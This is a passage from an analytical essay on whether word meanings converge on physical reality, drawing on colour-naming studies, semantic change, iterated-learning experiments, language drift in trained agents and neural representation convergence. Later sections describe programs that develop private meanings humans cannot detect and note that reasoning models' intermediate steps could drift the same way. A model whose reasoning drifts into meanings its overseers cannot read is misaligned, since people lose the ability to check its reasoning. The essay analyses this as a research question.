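Wavelength varies continuously, so no physical boundary separates green from blue. Zaslavsky and colleagues measured how accurate colour words are using a standard model of human colour perception, in which the distance between two nearby colours reflects how different they look to people. So an accurate word tells the listener how a thing looks. Two surfaces can reflect different mixtures of wavelengths and still look identical, and an efficient colour vocabulary would give them the same name. Animals with different eyes would have different efficient vocabularies for the same surfaces.

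A defender of convergence can reasonably reply that eyes are physical too, so colour words have settled on a physical relation between surfaces and eyes. But then the target of convergence depends on who is speaking.

Differences in eyesight don't seem to explain why languages differ in their colour words. Josserand and colleagues suggested in 2021 that strong sunlight yellows the lens of the eye, which might explain why many languages in sunny places use one word for green and blue. Hardy and colleagues reply that the visual system compensates for this yellowing. In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers asked two groups of adults, with average ages of 23 and 74, to name colour samples. The opacity of the participants' eyes varied by a factor of 41, but this made no detectable difference to their use of "blue". Japanese once had a single word, *ao*, for green and blue, and later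 acquired *midori* for green, although there is no evidence that sunlight in Japan decreased.

Hardy and colleagues think that speakers' needs are a simpler explanation. As trade and manufacturing bring in more objects that differ only in colour, people have more reason to tell colours apart by name. Wnuk, Verkerk and colleagues dispute part of this, arguing that a community can have a rich and efficient colour vocabulary without colour technology. Needs may still affect which colours get the most precise names. *The role of history in how efficient color names evolve* (Moser, 2024) reports a 2021 finding by University of Pennsylvania researchers that the need to communicate about reds and yellows is high across languages.

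However, nobody has measured well how often people need to mention each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated these needs from the naming data they were trying to explain, though they tested the estimate on languages they had left out. When they assumed that people need all colours equally, the average shortfall rose only from 0.18 to 0.24 bits, but the mismatch between predicted and actual categories roughly doubled. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik add that all the analyses they discuss assume the same needs in every language. We can't tell from such analyses how much of the variation comes from cultures having different uses for colour.

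A language's past also affects how it divides up colour. *Historical constraints on the evolution of efficient color naming* (2023) concludes that languages converge on a small set of systems that are efficient for communication, and that a language's existing vocabulary biases which of them it reaches next. History has a weaker effect here than it had on Mark Wilson's islanders, whose first sight of an aeroplane decided whether "bird" would cover it.

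The same is true of number words, even though their subject has a much more definite structure. English builds its numerals on ten, while some languages build theirs on twenty. Both systems can name every number in their range exactly, so neither leads to more errors. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik note that base ten is by far the most common, and that scholars usually trace it to counting on fingers rather than to arithmetic. When two vocabularies are both perfectly accurate, speakers can't choose between them on accuracy, and a weak preference for something else is enough to determine which one they use.

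### From the world toward the speaker

Colour words are unusual because a speaker and listener can check them against the same sample. Most English words offer no such check, and historical linguists have found that meanings often change in a consistent direction.

In 1989 the linguist Elizabeth Traugott described a tendency for meanings to move from the situation described toward the speaker's attitude to it. "While" originally referred to time, as in "while it rained", and later also came to mean "although". "Must" expressed obligation, as in "you must leave", before it expressed the speaker's confidence in a conclusion, as in "you must be tired". Traugott used the histories of particular words as evidence, which establishes that the tendency exists but doesn't measure how often words follow it.

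Xu, Malt and Srinivasan (2017), in *Evolution of word meanings through metaphorical mapping*, tested a related tendency on a much larger scale, using about 5,000 recorded cases from the past 1,100 years in which English words from one area of meaning acquired metaphorical senses in another. In most cases, a few general features of the two areas, such as how external or how closely tied to the body they were, could predict which one had been the starting point. Lehigh University's *The Evolution of Word Sense* gives the example of "grasp", which was used for objects before it was used for ideas.

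Many words start with something people can see or handle and extend to thoughts, feelings and judgments, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if meanings converged on physical reality. But the old sense often survives, so we can still grasp a handle as well as an idea. A supporter of the convergence claim could also say that the physical sense helps us understand the metaphorical one, because someone who had never held anything would find it harder to see why understanding is like grasping. That would make physical experience a common source of new meanings, but it wouldn't draw later meanings back toward it.

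### Has English become more concrete?

Hills and Adelman (2015), in *Recent evolution of learnability in American English from 1800 to 2000*, found a trend that seems to go the other way. They used people's ratings of about 40,000 English words on a 1 to 5 scale of concreteness, roughly how easily a word brings to mind something perceptible. "Dog", for instance, is more concrete than "truth". For each year they calculated the average score, weighting each word by how often it appeared.

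| Texts | Size | Correlation between concreteness and date |
|---|---|---|
| American books in Google's collection | 355 billion words | 0.86 |
| Corpus of Historical American English | 400 million words | 0.89 |
| Presidents' inaugural addresses | 487 to 7,189 words in each of the shortest and longest | 0.77 |

Part of the rise in average concreteness came from a decline in grammatical words such as "the" and "of", but concreteness also rose within nouns, verbs and prepositions separately. The rise remained when Hills and Adelman counted only words that already existed in 1800.

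These figures show a change in which words people use, but do not by themselves show that any word changed its meaning. The ratings are recent, so a word gets the same score in 1820 as in 2000, which can mislead. Suppose writers in 1820 used a word that would have scored 4 then but has since faded to 2, and modern writers use a newer word that scores 4. The two texts would have seemed equally concrete to readers of their own time, but modern ratings would make the older one look more abstract. The word "disaster" has faded, for example, from referring to dire events to covering minor problems such as a bad haircut.

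Hills and Adelman anticipated the problem and compared the recent ratings with a 1968 set of ratings for 925 nouns. The two sets correlated at 0.94 and showed no systematic change. This is evidence that those nouns didn't fade over 45 years, but it can't rule out fading among other words or during the previous century and a half.

Bryor Snefjella and colleagues dealt with this by estimating each word's concreteness separately for each decade, based on how people used it at the time. *Historical evolution of concrete and abstract language revisited* gives scores for 25,000 words over 15 decades, from the 1850s to the 2000s. When the team repeated the analysis of distinct words with these scores, their results contradicted those of Hills and Adelman. The scores are computer estimates rather than ratings by readers of the time, but they are based on usage from the right period. The apparent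 rise in concreteness is therefore weak evidence that meanings have been moving toward the physical world.

Even if the rise in concreteness were certain, it would be weak evidence that meanings converge on physical reality. Hills and Adelman think that concrete words spread because people notice, learn and remember them more easily, especially when many speakers are learning English as a second language. Immigration to the United States correlated with concreteness at 0.96 in the book data, but two quantities that rise over the same period often correlate. Their explanation does not involve failed predictions. A word that is easy to picture, such as "Butterfingers", can also match no division in nature, and "gene" matches one fairly well despite being hard to picture.

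### Laws of semantic change

If correction were strong, frequently used words might change more slowly, since speakers have more chances to find out that they are misusing them. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, reported this pattern in six collections of text covering four languages and two centuries.

Their method relies on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a computer calculates from the words that tend to appear near a given word. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, so each word has a position in a kind of space. The researchers calculated these positions separately for different periods, lined up the results, and took the distance a word had moved as its amount of change. They proposed two laws:

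- **The law of conformity:** the rate of change falls as a power of a word's frequency. If the power were one half, a word 100 times as common would change a tenth as fast.
- **The law of innovation:** among equally frequent words, those with more senses change faster.

Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman (2017), in *Outta Control*, objected that nobody had checked what the method would find if no meanings had changed. They ran it on control texts where change was impossible, for example by shuffling texts from different periods together before dividing them up again. A real law should have disappeared or weakened in these texts. They found that the link with frequency was largely an artefact of the method, and the link with number of senses largely a side effect of frequency.

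Suppose, for example, that "bank" appears near "river" exactly half the time in every period. In a sample of 100 uses, chance alone will typically move the observed share by about 5 percentage points, and two such samples will typically differ by about 7. Two samples of 10,000 uses will typically differ by only about 0.7. A word with 100 times as many uses therefore seems to change a tenth as much, as in the example of the law of conformity, even though neither word has changed.

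Dubossarsky and colleagues also proved mathematically that embeddings based on counts depend on frequency in a way that prevents researchers from isolating the effect of frequency. The survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) describes the existence of such laws as an open question and cites a study in which the law of conformity appeared in comparisons between texts by different political groups, or in different genres. This could mean that common words vary less in every respect, but the same result would be expected if the method produced the law.

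Even if the law of conformity were true, it would not establish the strength premise. People who use a word often also hear it often, so its meaning might stay the same because they imitate one another, even without feedback from the physical world. Historical texts reflect both influences together, which is one reason to study words in laboratory experiments, where researchers can remove the feedback and see which effects remain.

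### How strong is correction by the world?

The mathematical argument for the strength premise was that random pressures partly cancel out, so even a weak correction eventually overtakes them. The English record makes this less convincing. For about a thousand years, metaphor has extended English words mostly from physical to mental senses, and a steady pressure in one direction does not cancel out. Correction could still overcome that pressure if it were stronger, but many of these words are subject to little correction. For example, saying "I grasp your point" does not lead to a bad result just because no hand is involved.

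Correction does seem strong where a misunderstanding shows up quickly and both people can see what went wrong. Nafaanra is the clearest example, but there correction kept the vocabulary as a whole useful for distinguishing colours, while individual words could still narrow in meaning as new ones arrived. Something similar happened to English words for animals. Old English *dēor* meant an animal of any kind, and its modern form, "deer", covers a single family. Speakers could still talk about other animals, because they had "beast" and later "animal". But if people had kept repeating an instruction from the year 900 to protect every *dēor*, using the current form of the word, the instruction would no longer cover wolves.

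## Words passed between learners, in the laboratory and in trained agents

Experiments can separate the physical world's influence on words from the influence of people copying one another. In one kind, people learn words from earlier learners, and researchers never tell them whether they used a word well, which removes correction by the world. In another, researchers reward two computer programs for completing a task, whatever words they use, which leaves correction by the world as almost the only pressure on those words.

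### Chains of learners

In 2001 the linguist Simon Kirby introduced a model of language change called iterated learning. The first learner sees some examples of a language, such as words paired with objects, and works out what language might have produced them. She then produces examples for a second learner, who does the same for a third, and so on. Each learner sees only a sample of the previous learner's language and has to guess the rest.

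Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up if every learner uses Bayes's rule. Each learner starts with a prior, which gives every possible language a probability before she has heard anything. When she hears someone speak, she multiplies each language's prior probability by the probability that a speaker of that language would have said what she heard. She then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives her the posterior probabilities. She picks a language at random, with each language's chance of being picked equal to its posterior probability.

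Suppose there are two possible languages, and every learner gives the first a prior probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. The languages differ over whether the word "gavagai", which Griffiths and Kalish borrow from Quine, applies to a certain object. A speaker of the first language who is shown the object says "gavagai" with probability 0.9, and a speaker of the second says it with probability 0.1. Each learner hears one response.

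If she hears "gavagai", the first language gets 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and the second gets 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the posterior for the first is 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95. If the speaker stays silent, the first language gets 0.07 and the second gets 0.27, so the posterior for the first is about 0.21.

A learner whose predecessor spoke the first language therefore picks it with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.21, or about 0.88. If her predecessor spoke the second language, she picks the first with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.21, or about 0.28. The table shows how likely a learner is to speak the first language at different points in the chain.

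| Learners after the first speaker | First speaker used the first language | First speaker used the second language |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 28% |
| 2 | 81% | 45% |
| 5 | 72% | 65% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% |

In the long run, learners leave the first language as often as they join it. If its share is *x*, then 0.12*x* = 0.28(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.7, the same as the prior. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the long-run shares match the prior for any number of languages, provided all learners have the same prior and the chain can get from any language to any other. Unlike the original speaker's language, which affects the chain only once, the prior affects every learner.

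Giving learners more evidence makes the chain change more slowly, but the first language's share still approaches 0.7. If each learner hears three responses instead of one, the chance of switching from the second language to the first falls from 28 to about 8 percent, and the chance of switching back falls from 12 to about 3 percent.

This is a problem for the convergence argument, because a language's usefulness has no effect in the model. If the second language helped people find food, it would still end up with only 30 percent of the learners. The proportions become stable, but no single chain settles on one language. In the example with one response, a chain keeps the first language for about eight learners on average, switches to the second for three or four, and then switches back.

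A defender of convergence can reply that people's priors are not arbitrary. Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that makes a language easier or harder to adopt, including memory limits and knowledge from other experience. If experience or evolution has fitted people's expectations to the world, a chain that settles on those expectations will also come to fit the world. But it will settle just as reliably on expectations that don't fit the world, such as a preference for a small vocabulary.

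The result also depends on learners picking languages at random according to the posterior. If they instead always choose the most probable language, then with a prior of 0.7 for the first language, a learner chooses the first if she hears "gavagai" and the second if she hears nothing. Whichever language her predecessor spoke, she has a one in ten chance of choosing the other, so each language ends up with half the learners despite the prior. With a prior of 0.95, she would choose the first language whatever she heard, and the second would disappear at once. Griffiths and Kalish think random choice is a reasonable assumption because experiments often find that people choose options in proportion to their probabilities.

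### A world with gaps in it

Griffiths and Kalish also assume that the objects learners see give no information about which language is likely. Perfors and Navarro (2014), in *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world*, dropped this assumption and found that languages then depend on the world as well as on the learners' prior.

For example, suppose the first language sorts squares by size and the second by brightness, with priors of 0.7 and 0.3 as before. Suppose also that nearly all the squares learners see are very dark or very light, and that learners think such squares are seven times as likely where the language sorts by brightness. Before anyone has spoken, the first language then has a weight of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and the second has a weight of 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, so the second has a probability of 2.1 / 2.8 = 0.75. If every learner sees similar squares, the second language's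 long-run share is 75 percent instead of 30 percent.

An earlier version of the work, *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* (Perfors and Navarro, 2011), gives the general result. If each learner sees a representative sample of objects, a language's long-run share is approximately the probability that a typical learner would give it after seeing the objects but before hearing any words. Perfors and Navarro call it an open question whether real learners connect languages with the world in this way. They think it plausible for words, since children see many things before they start to talk, but it is less obvious for grammar.

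They then tested the idea on people, adapting a method that Kirby and two colleagues had used in 2008. The participants learned made-up words for 36 squares, which came in six sizes and six shades from black to white. In one version of the experiment, the sizes and shades were evenly spaced. In another, a gap separated the three smallest sizes from the three largest, and in a third, a gap separated the dark shades from the light ones.

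Each chain had twenty people. The first person learned 36 random words, one for each square. Everyone trained on half the squares and then typed words for all 36, and the next person learned from those answers. Nobody was told whether an answer was right.

Perfors and Navarro compared the final languages with two simple divisions of the squares, one into large and small and the other into dark and light. A score of 1 means the language divided the squares in exactly that way, and a score of 0 means it matched no better than chance.

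| Squares | Match with large/small | Match with dark/light |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gap in size | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Gap in brightness | 0.07 | 0.70 |

There were only two chains for each version, so these scores are rough. But the effect is large, and it supports the part of the single-target premise that says different chains of learners tend to put a boundary between words where the world has an obvious gap. It gives less support to the feedback premise. No participant made a failed prediction or suffered for misusing a word, so the squares shaped the vocabulary just by being seen.

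The experiment also made the single target easy to find by putting a gap in only one property at a time. Carr, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World*, ran three chain experiments in which the things to be named varied continuously, without clear boundaries. Shared categories can arise here too, so a shared category doesn't show that there was a boundary in the world for people to find.

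Other experiments found what Griffiths and Kalish had predicted. Kalish and two co-authors (2007) had people learn how one quantity depended on another, each from the previous person's answers. Over time, the answers settled on the relationships people were inclined to expect. Perfors and Navarro point out that earlier experiments of this kind had never varied the structure of the world, so they could easily have missed its influence.

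Words disappear when a language is only learned and not used to communicate. In all the chains of squares, the number of words fell sharply at first, because a language with fewer words is easier to remember. The easiest language would have one word for everything, but nobody could use it to ask for anything in particular. *Amount of Learning and Signal Stability Modulate Emergence of Structure and Iconicity* reports that when participants also have to communicate with the words, the mini-languages in these experiments become easier to learn and more systematic. The need to communicate therefore stops a vocabulary from collapsing, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular word keeps its meaning, as experiments with artificial agents show.

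### "Punk" for "child"

Chain experiments usually start with meaningless words. To test whether success at a task preserves the meanings words already have, researchers can take programs that use English and reward them only for succeeding at the task.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, trained two translation programs together. The first translated French sentences into English, and the second translated that English into German. Both had already learned from human translations. In the further training, the first program's reward depended on how likely the second was to produce the correct German from the English it received. The second program kept learning too, so each could adapt to the other. Nothing else in this training gave either program an incentive to use English words in their usual senses.

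The researchers scored both the English and the German by how closely they matched human translations, on a scale where higher is better.

| Training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second program trained further | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both trained, with a reward for the German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Extra reward for matching a photograph | 14.2 | 26.2 |
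| Extra reward for plausible English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Extra rewards for both | 23.7 | 27.9 |

When both programs trained for the German alone, the German improved but the English became much worse. Some messages became ungrammatical, repeating "table" over and over, and at least one word changed its meaning. In 35 test sentences whose human translation contained "child", one version of the first program wrote "punk" 15 times, although no training text had connected "punk" with children. In both examples the researchers give, the second program translated "punk" as *Kind*, the German for "child", although it got another part of one sentence wrong.

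This is a small, real case of the exchange Putnam imagined between "cat" and "cherry". If one program starts using "punk" for children and the other starts reading it that way, every translation that was right before is still right. The reward depends on the whole path from French to German, so it is the same whether the English in the middle has its ordinary meaning or two of its words are swapped. An English speaker reading the message could tell the difference, but none took part in the training.

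This further training used captions of photographs, with each photograph captioned in all three languages. Lee and colleagues added a program that had learned which English captions go with which pictures, and rewarded messages that it matched to the right photograph. Rewarding plausible English mostly repaired the grammar. The photographs improved the choice of words, and with both rewards the researchers found no swaps like "punk" for "child".

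The experiment supports the view that the physical world and human convention together kept the meanings in place, but it can't separate their effects. The matching program had learned from captions that people wrote, so it brought in the ordinary English use of "child" along with pictures of children. A picture without any captions could not have shown that "child" was the right word rather than "punk".

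The drift didn't help with the task either. The programs with both extra rewards produced better German than the ones that were free to invent their own code. So the meanings changed because nothing in the reward penalized the change, not because the new code worked better than English.

### True sentences with a private meaning

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, found a kind of drift that is harder to notice. In their game, a speaker program describes one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener program has to pick the right scene. They distinguish three ways in which the speaker's language can depart from ordinary English:

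- **Structural drift:** the message stops being fluent or grammatical, as when one program produced "camping" again and again.
- **Semantic drift:** the message no longer fits the picture if we take its words literally. One program used "tree" for the ground.
- **Pragmatic drift:** the listener program takes the message to convey something that a human listener would not.

The most extreme programs learned to communicate without starting from any English. On the harder pairs of pictures, they succeeded 98 percent of the time with each other, while human listeners guessed correctly 50 percent of the time, no better than chance.

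To isolate pragmatic drift, the researchers let the speaker program choose only from captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent English and true of the picture. When training adjusted only how the speaker chose a caption, human listeners scored 92 percent and the listener program 88. When training could also adjust how both programs processed the pictures, the listener program's score rose to 96 percent and the human score fell to 88.

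In one round the speaker program chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only have guessed which picture was meant, but the listener program picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two programs had come to give the sentence an extra meaning, perhaps that Mike's hat was yellow or that the picture was darker. The word "hat" still applied only to hats, and checking whether each caption was true would have turned up no errors.

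The effect was modest, with the human score falling by only four points. It matters because people often check language by asking whether its statements are true, and the programs passed that test while conveying information that people could not detect.

One remedy was to train the speaker with a listener that had learned from human captions and could no longer change. This raised human success from 69 to 75 percent with one of the simpler training methods, but lowered it slightly with another. A second remedy was to penalise a speaker for moving too far from its original language model. Chatbot developers later used a similar penalty when training models on people's ratings. Both remedies keep the words close to existing human usage instead of relying on success to do so.

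### A theorem about many tasks

Training for success can preserve the meanings of words without such remedies if the same words have to serve several tasks. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, proved this for a very simple game. An instructor sees either a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". An executor, who can't see the shape, then pushes one of two buttons. In the first task, they succeed if the executor pushes red for a triangle and blue for a square.

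Let *p* be the probability that the instructor says "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. Let *q* be the probability that the executor pushes the button the message names. They succeed if both do the expected thing or if both do the opposite, so their chance of success is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

They can therefore succeed every time in two ways. Either *p* and *q* are both 1, and the words keep their English meanings, or both are 0, and the meanings of "red" and "blue" have switched.

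Training moves each probability in the direction that improves the chance of success. It raises *p* if *q* is above ½ and lowers it if *q* is below ½, and it changes *q* in the same way according to *p*. The sum *p* + *q* therefore moves away from 1. Both probabilities end at 1 if the sum starts above 1, and at 0 if it starts below 1.

An executor that starts out obeying most messages can still learn to reverse their meanings. If the executor initially obeys 70 percent of the time but the instructor sends the expected message only 20 percent of the time, the two rates add up to 0.9. Because this is less than 1, the executor gradually learns to push blue when it reads "push red". Their success rate rises from 38 to 100 percent as the meanings change.

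Jacob and colleagues then add a second task with the opposite rule, in which a triangle calls for blue and a square for red. Each task has its own instructor, but they share one executor. If both instructors begin with the same *p*, and *q* begins above ½, *q* always rises to 1. The value of *p* no longer matters, because an instructor who starts badly in one task starts equally well in the other. At first, if the executor changed how it read the messages, it would gain as much in one task as it lost in the other. Meanwhile, each instructor adapts to the executor, and soon both have a reason to rely on the English meanings.

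The proof requires both instructors to start with the same value of *p*. If the executor obeys 70 percent of the time, and *p* starts at 0.2 for the first instructor and 0.6 for the second, the same equations imply that the meanings switch after all. In this case, both instructors initially send the wrong message more often than not, so neither task pushes the executor to keep the English meanings. The theorem also covers only agents with a single adjustable probability each, as Jacob and colleagues acknowledge.

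They therefore tested the idea in a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy an opponent's base. One neural network chose from 500 common human instructions, such as "attack with dragon", and another controlled the army. Both first learned from games in which one person had instructed another, and then trained only on wins and losses. The researchers created several tasks by changing how effective each kind of soldier was against the others.

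Before this further training, the networks won 30 percent of games under the original rules. Training on those rules alone raised this to 66 percent, and training on three sets of rules raised it to 77. To measure drift, the researchers paired each executor with the instructor that had only imitated people, because an executor that had drifted further from the human meanings should do worse with that instructor. The executor trained on one set of rules won 48 percent of these games, and the one trained on three sets won 61. This suggests that training on more sets of rules reduced drift. It did not eliminate drift, and the executor trained on three sets still sometimes built the wrong soldiers.

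One change, the drift of "swordman" toward meaning "spearman", is especially hard to reconcile with the feedback premise. Jacob and colleagues think it happened because spearmen were slightly stronger in the original game, so an executor that misread "swordman" as "spearman" won more often. If so, the consequences of using the word rewarded the mistake instead of correcting it. Likewise, a person who misreads a recipe and likes the result better may never find out what the cook meant. Varying the game's rules helps because a misreading that wins under one set of rules may lose under another.

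The theorem gives less support to the claim that meanings converge on a particular physical target, because it works equally well in reverse. If *q* starts below ½, it falls to 0, and the executor settles on reading "red" as blue. Having several tasks therefore preserves whichever meaning had a head start, which in the experiments came from human usage.

### Agents that succeed by misunderstanding each other

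*Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) shows that agents can succeed every time without sharing a code. The two programs in the translation game did share one after their language drifted, though outsiders couldn't read it. In the 2025 game, one agent sees a state of its surroundings, such as a red or green light, and sends a signal. Another agent, in a separate room, hears the signal and opens or closes a switch. Both then receive the same reward, but the sender never sees what the receiver did. The agents take turns sending and receiving, and no one tells them which action goes with which light.

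Suppose red calls for closing the switch and green for opening it, and that the agents use the signal "ba" as follows.

| | Says "ba" when the light is | On hearing "ba" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | red | opens the switch |
| Agent B | green | closes the switch |

When A sees red, it says "ba" and B correctly closes the switch. When B sees green, it says "ba" and A correctly opens it. If they use a second signal in the opposite way, they never fail. But the listener always does the opposite of what the speaker would have done on hearing the same signal.

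A could also draw a false conclusion about the world. It says "ba" when it sees red and opens the switch when it hears "ba", and both actions always earn a reward. If it assumes that B understands "ba" in the same way, it will conclude that red calls for opening the switch. So the agents succeed every time without sharing a meaning, and they could form a false belief that no further round between them would correct.

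This was common. In 1,000 runs with two agents, all pairs learned to coordinate almost perfectly, but the receiver did what the sender would have done only about half the time. In roughly 40 percent of runs the agents always understood each other in this sense, and in another 40 percent they never did. When a third agent joined, the groups recovered only about 80 percent of the maximum reward, even after 10,000 more rounds. The groups that had trouble were those whose original two agents had misunderstood each other.

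Three agents who all talked to one another from the start almost never had this problem, and in 98 percent of rounds receivers did what senders would have done. Two agents can succeed by misunderstanding only if they use "ba" in opposite ways, like A and B. A third agent has to use it like one of them, and the two who use it the same way will fail when they talk to each other. When the researchers prevented one pair from talking, the misunderstandings came back, because those two could use "ba" the same way without ever finding out that this didn't work between them. Having more agents did not help by itself. Four agents in two groups, who spoke only to members of the other group, did no better.

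The game is deliberately more extreme than everyday life, where people can usually see what a listener does and notice if it isn't what they meant. Kondylidis and colleagues chose separate rooms to represent agents that perceive the world very differently, such as a person and a machine. They have not yet repeated the experiments with people.

### What a change of meaning costs

Success at a task preserves a word's meaning only if changing the meaning would make some task fail. "Punk" could come to mean "child" because the two programs changed together and had no other partners. Old English *dēor* could narrow to "deer" because other words covered the rest of the animals. Neither change caused a failure that would have reversed it.

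Most human words are better protected than "punk" was, because people use them with many partners and for many purposes. Jacob and colleagues cite evidence that word meanings change slowly compared with the tasks people use them for. Such varied use would also preserve a word like "jade", which covers two minerals, so the protection does not depend on a word matching a natural division. Silvey (2014), in *The communicative emergence and cultural evolution of word meanings*, argues more generally that word meanings are conventions, and rejects the common assumption that they correspond to stable concepts people derive from the structure of the world before they have language.

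The same considerations apply to reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train many of them partly by rewarding correct final answers, so a word in the steps could acquire an unusual sense without making the answer worse, as could a word in the English messages between Lee and colleagues' two translation programs. The model also reads its own steps, so there is no third partner to expose the change. But it starts from an enormous amount of human text and uses the same vocabulary for many kinds of problems, and the strategy game suggests that variety slows drift. Whether a person can assume that such a model's words have their ordinary meanings therefore depends on how it was trained, and a high score on the final answers would not show that they do.

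## Separately trained neural networks: whether learners find the same categories

The two programs in the translation game could drift together because they exchanged messages. Networks that different companies train on different data can't coordinate like this. If they still sort things into the same categories, they must have something else in common. It could be the world they learn about, as the single-target premise implies, or similarities in their data or design.

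### Comparing two networks

A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called its representation. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether items with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other. They can't compare the lists directly, because the seventh number in one network's list doesn't correspond to the seventh in the other's.

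*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares two networks by counting how many of each item's nearest neighbours they share. Suppose a vision network places a photograph of a robin closest to ten other photographs, and a language network places the robin's caption closest to ten other captions. If three of those captions belong to three of those photographs, the robin scores 0.3. The networks' score is the average over all items.

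Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks that differed in design, training task and data. Networks that did well on more visual tasks resembled one another more closely than weak networks did. They then compared vision networks with language networks, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language network was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the vision networks represented as similar.

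The scores reached only about 0.16, so the networks shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Chance alone would give about 0.01 with 1,024 pictures. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 meant strong agreement hidden by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things, and the paper relates the hypothesis to convergent realism about science. It gives three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

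They also prove that certain idealised networks would converge. These networks learn which events occur together, and the similarity they assign to events *a* and *b* approaches, up to a constant,

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))].

Suppose snow appears in 10 percent of scenes, a sledge in 1 percent, and both in 0.8 percent. If snow and sledges were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.1 percent of scenes, so they appear together 8 times as often as they would by chance. A network that learns from photographs and one that learns from descriptions will both arrive at this ratio, as long as every event has exactly one photograph and one description. Real data do not meet this condition. Huh and colleagues note that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not capture what it is like to watch a total eclipse. *There Will Be a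 Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes other convergence proofs, which also depend on suitable assumptions about how the data arise.

### Broad agreement and fine disagreement

Some measures of similarity give high scores to networks that have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two causes. The first is the length of the list of numbers a network uses to represent each item. On measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the items, unrelated networks score above zero, and their scores rise as the lists get longer. The second is the number of layers in each network. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

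To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, redid the comparison each time, and counted only the similarity that exceeded what the shuffled captions produced. Before the correction, a language network's ability correlated at 0.86 with its CKA similarity to vision networks. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and presented it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

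Even the agreement about neighbours may extend only to broad categories. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours might be any vehicles, because the collection contains nothing closer. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the agreement score for one vision network and one language network fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger collection, a car's nearest neighbours in a vision network may be cars in the same pose, while those in a language network may be captions about the same model of car. Pairs of the same kind, either two vision networks or two language networks, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. So networks of the same kind make similar fine distinctions, but vision networks and language networks make different ones. Longer captions improved agreement only until they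 reached 100 to 250 words.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend continued in newer language networks. It partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction and common sense, but not when they used tests of reasoning and knowledge.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that these studies disagree partly because they measure agreement at different scales. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a collection of 15 million than in one of 1,024, so the larger collection tests agreement at a finer scale. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 percent of items instead of the nearest ten, the score stayed about the same as the collection grew.

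Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for lucky matches can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, it changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they chose the layers in advance, the trend stayed positive. So it is still unclear whether networks are converging on the same overall arrangement of items.

Mathematical results suggest that learners can share some structure without sharing all of it. In one simplified model, two learners with different training goals come to rank pairs of items by closeness in the same order, but the distances themselves differ. In another, two runs on the same data can end up with different distances because they started from different random settings, and more data does not remove the difference. Several predictions from these models failed in tests on ordinary networks that did not meet the models' assumptions.

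The evidence so far supports the single-target premise for broad categories, such as birds and vehicles, but is much weaker for fine ones. A car's pose and its model are both real features, so a network that groups cars by pose is no more mistaken than one that groups them by model.

### Whether shared categories fix reference

If networks that learn from pictures and networks that learn from text arrange things in similar ways, the arrangement alone might show which word goes with which pictures. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe a program that used this approach without being given any pictures paired with their words. In a small test with ten categories, its matching accuracy was as high as 100 percent. A version that could handle larger problems correctly classified 51 percent of the images in a standard test, where guessing would give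 10 percent.

The program uses the pattern of similarities to pair "cat" with pictures of cats and not with pictures of cherries, but this only links one set of representations to another. It therefore doesn't answer Putnam, who could apply the same permutation to what both sets represent. The word and the pictures would then both stand for cherries, and every similarity would stay the same.

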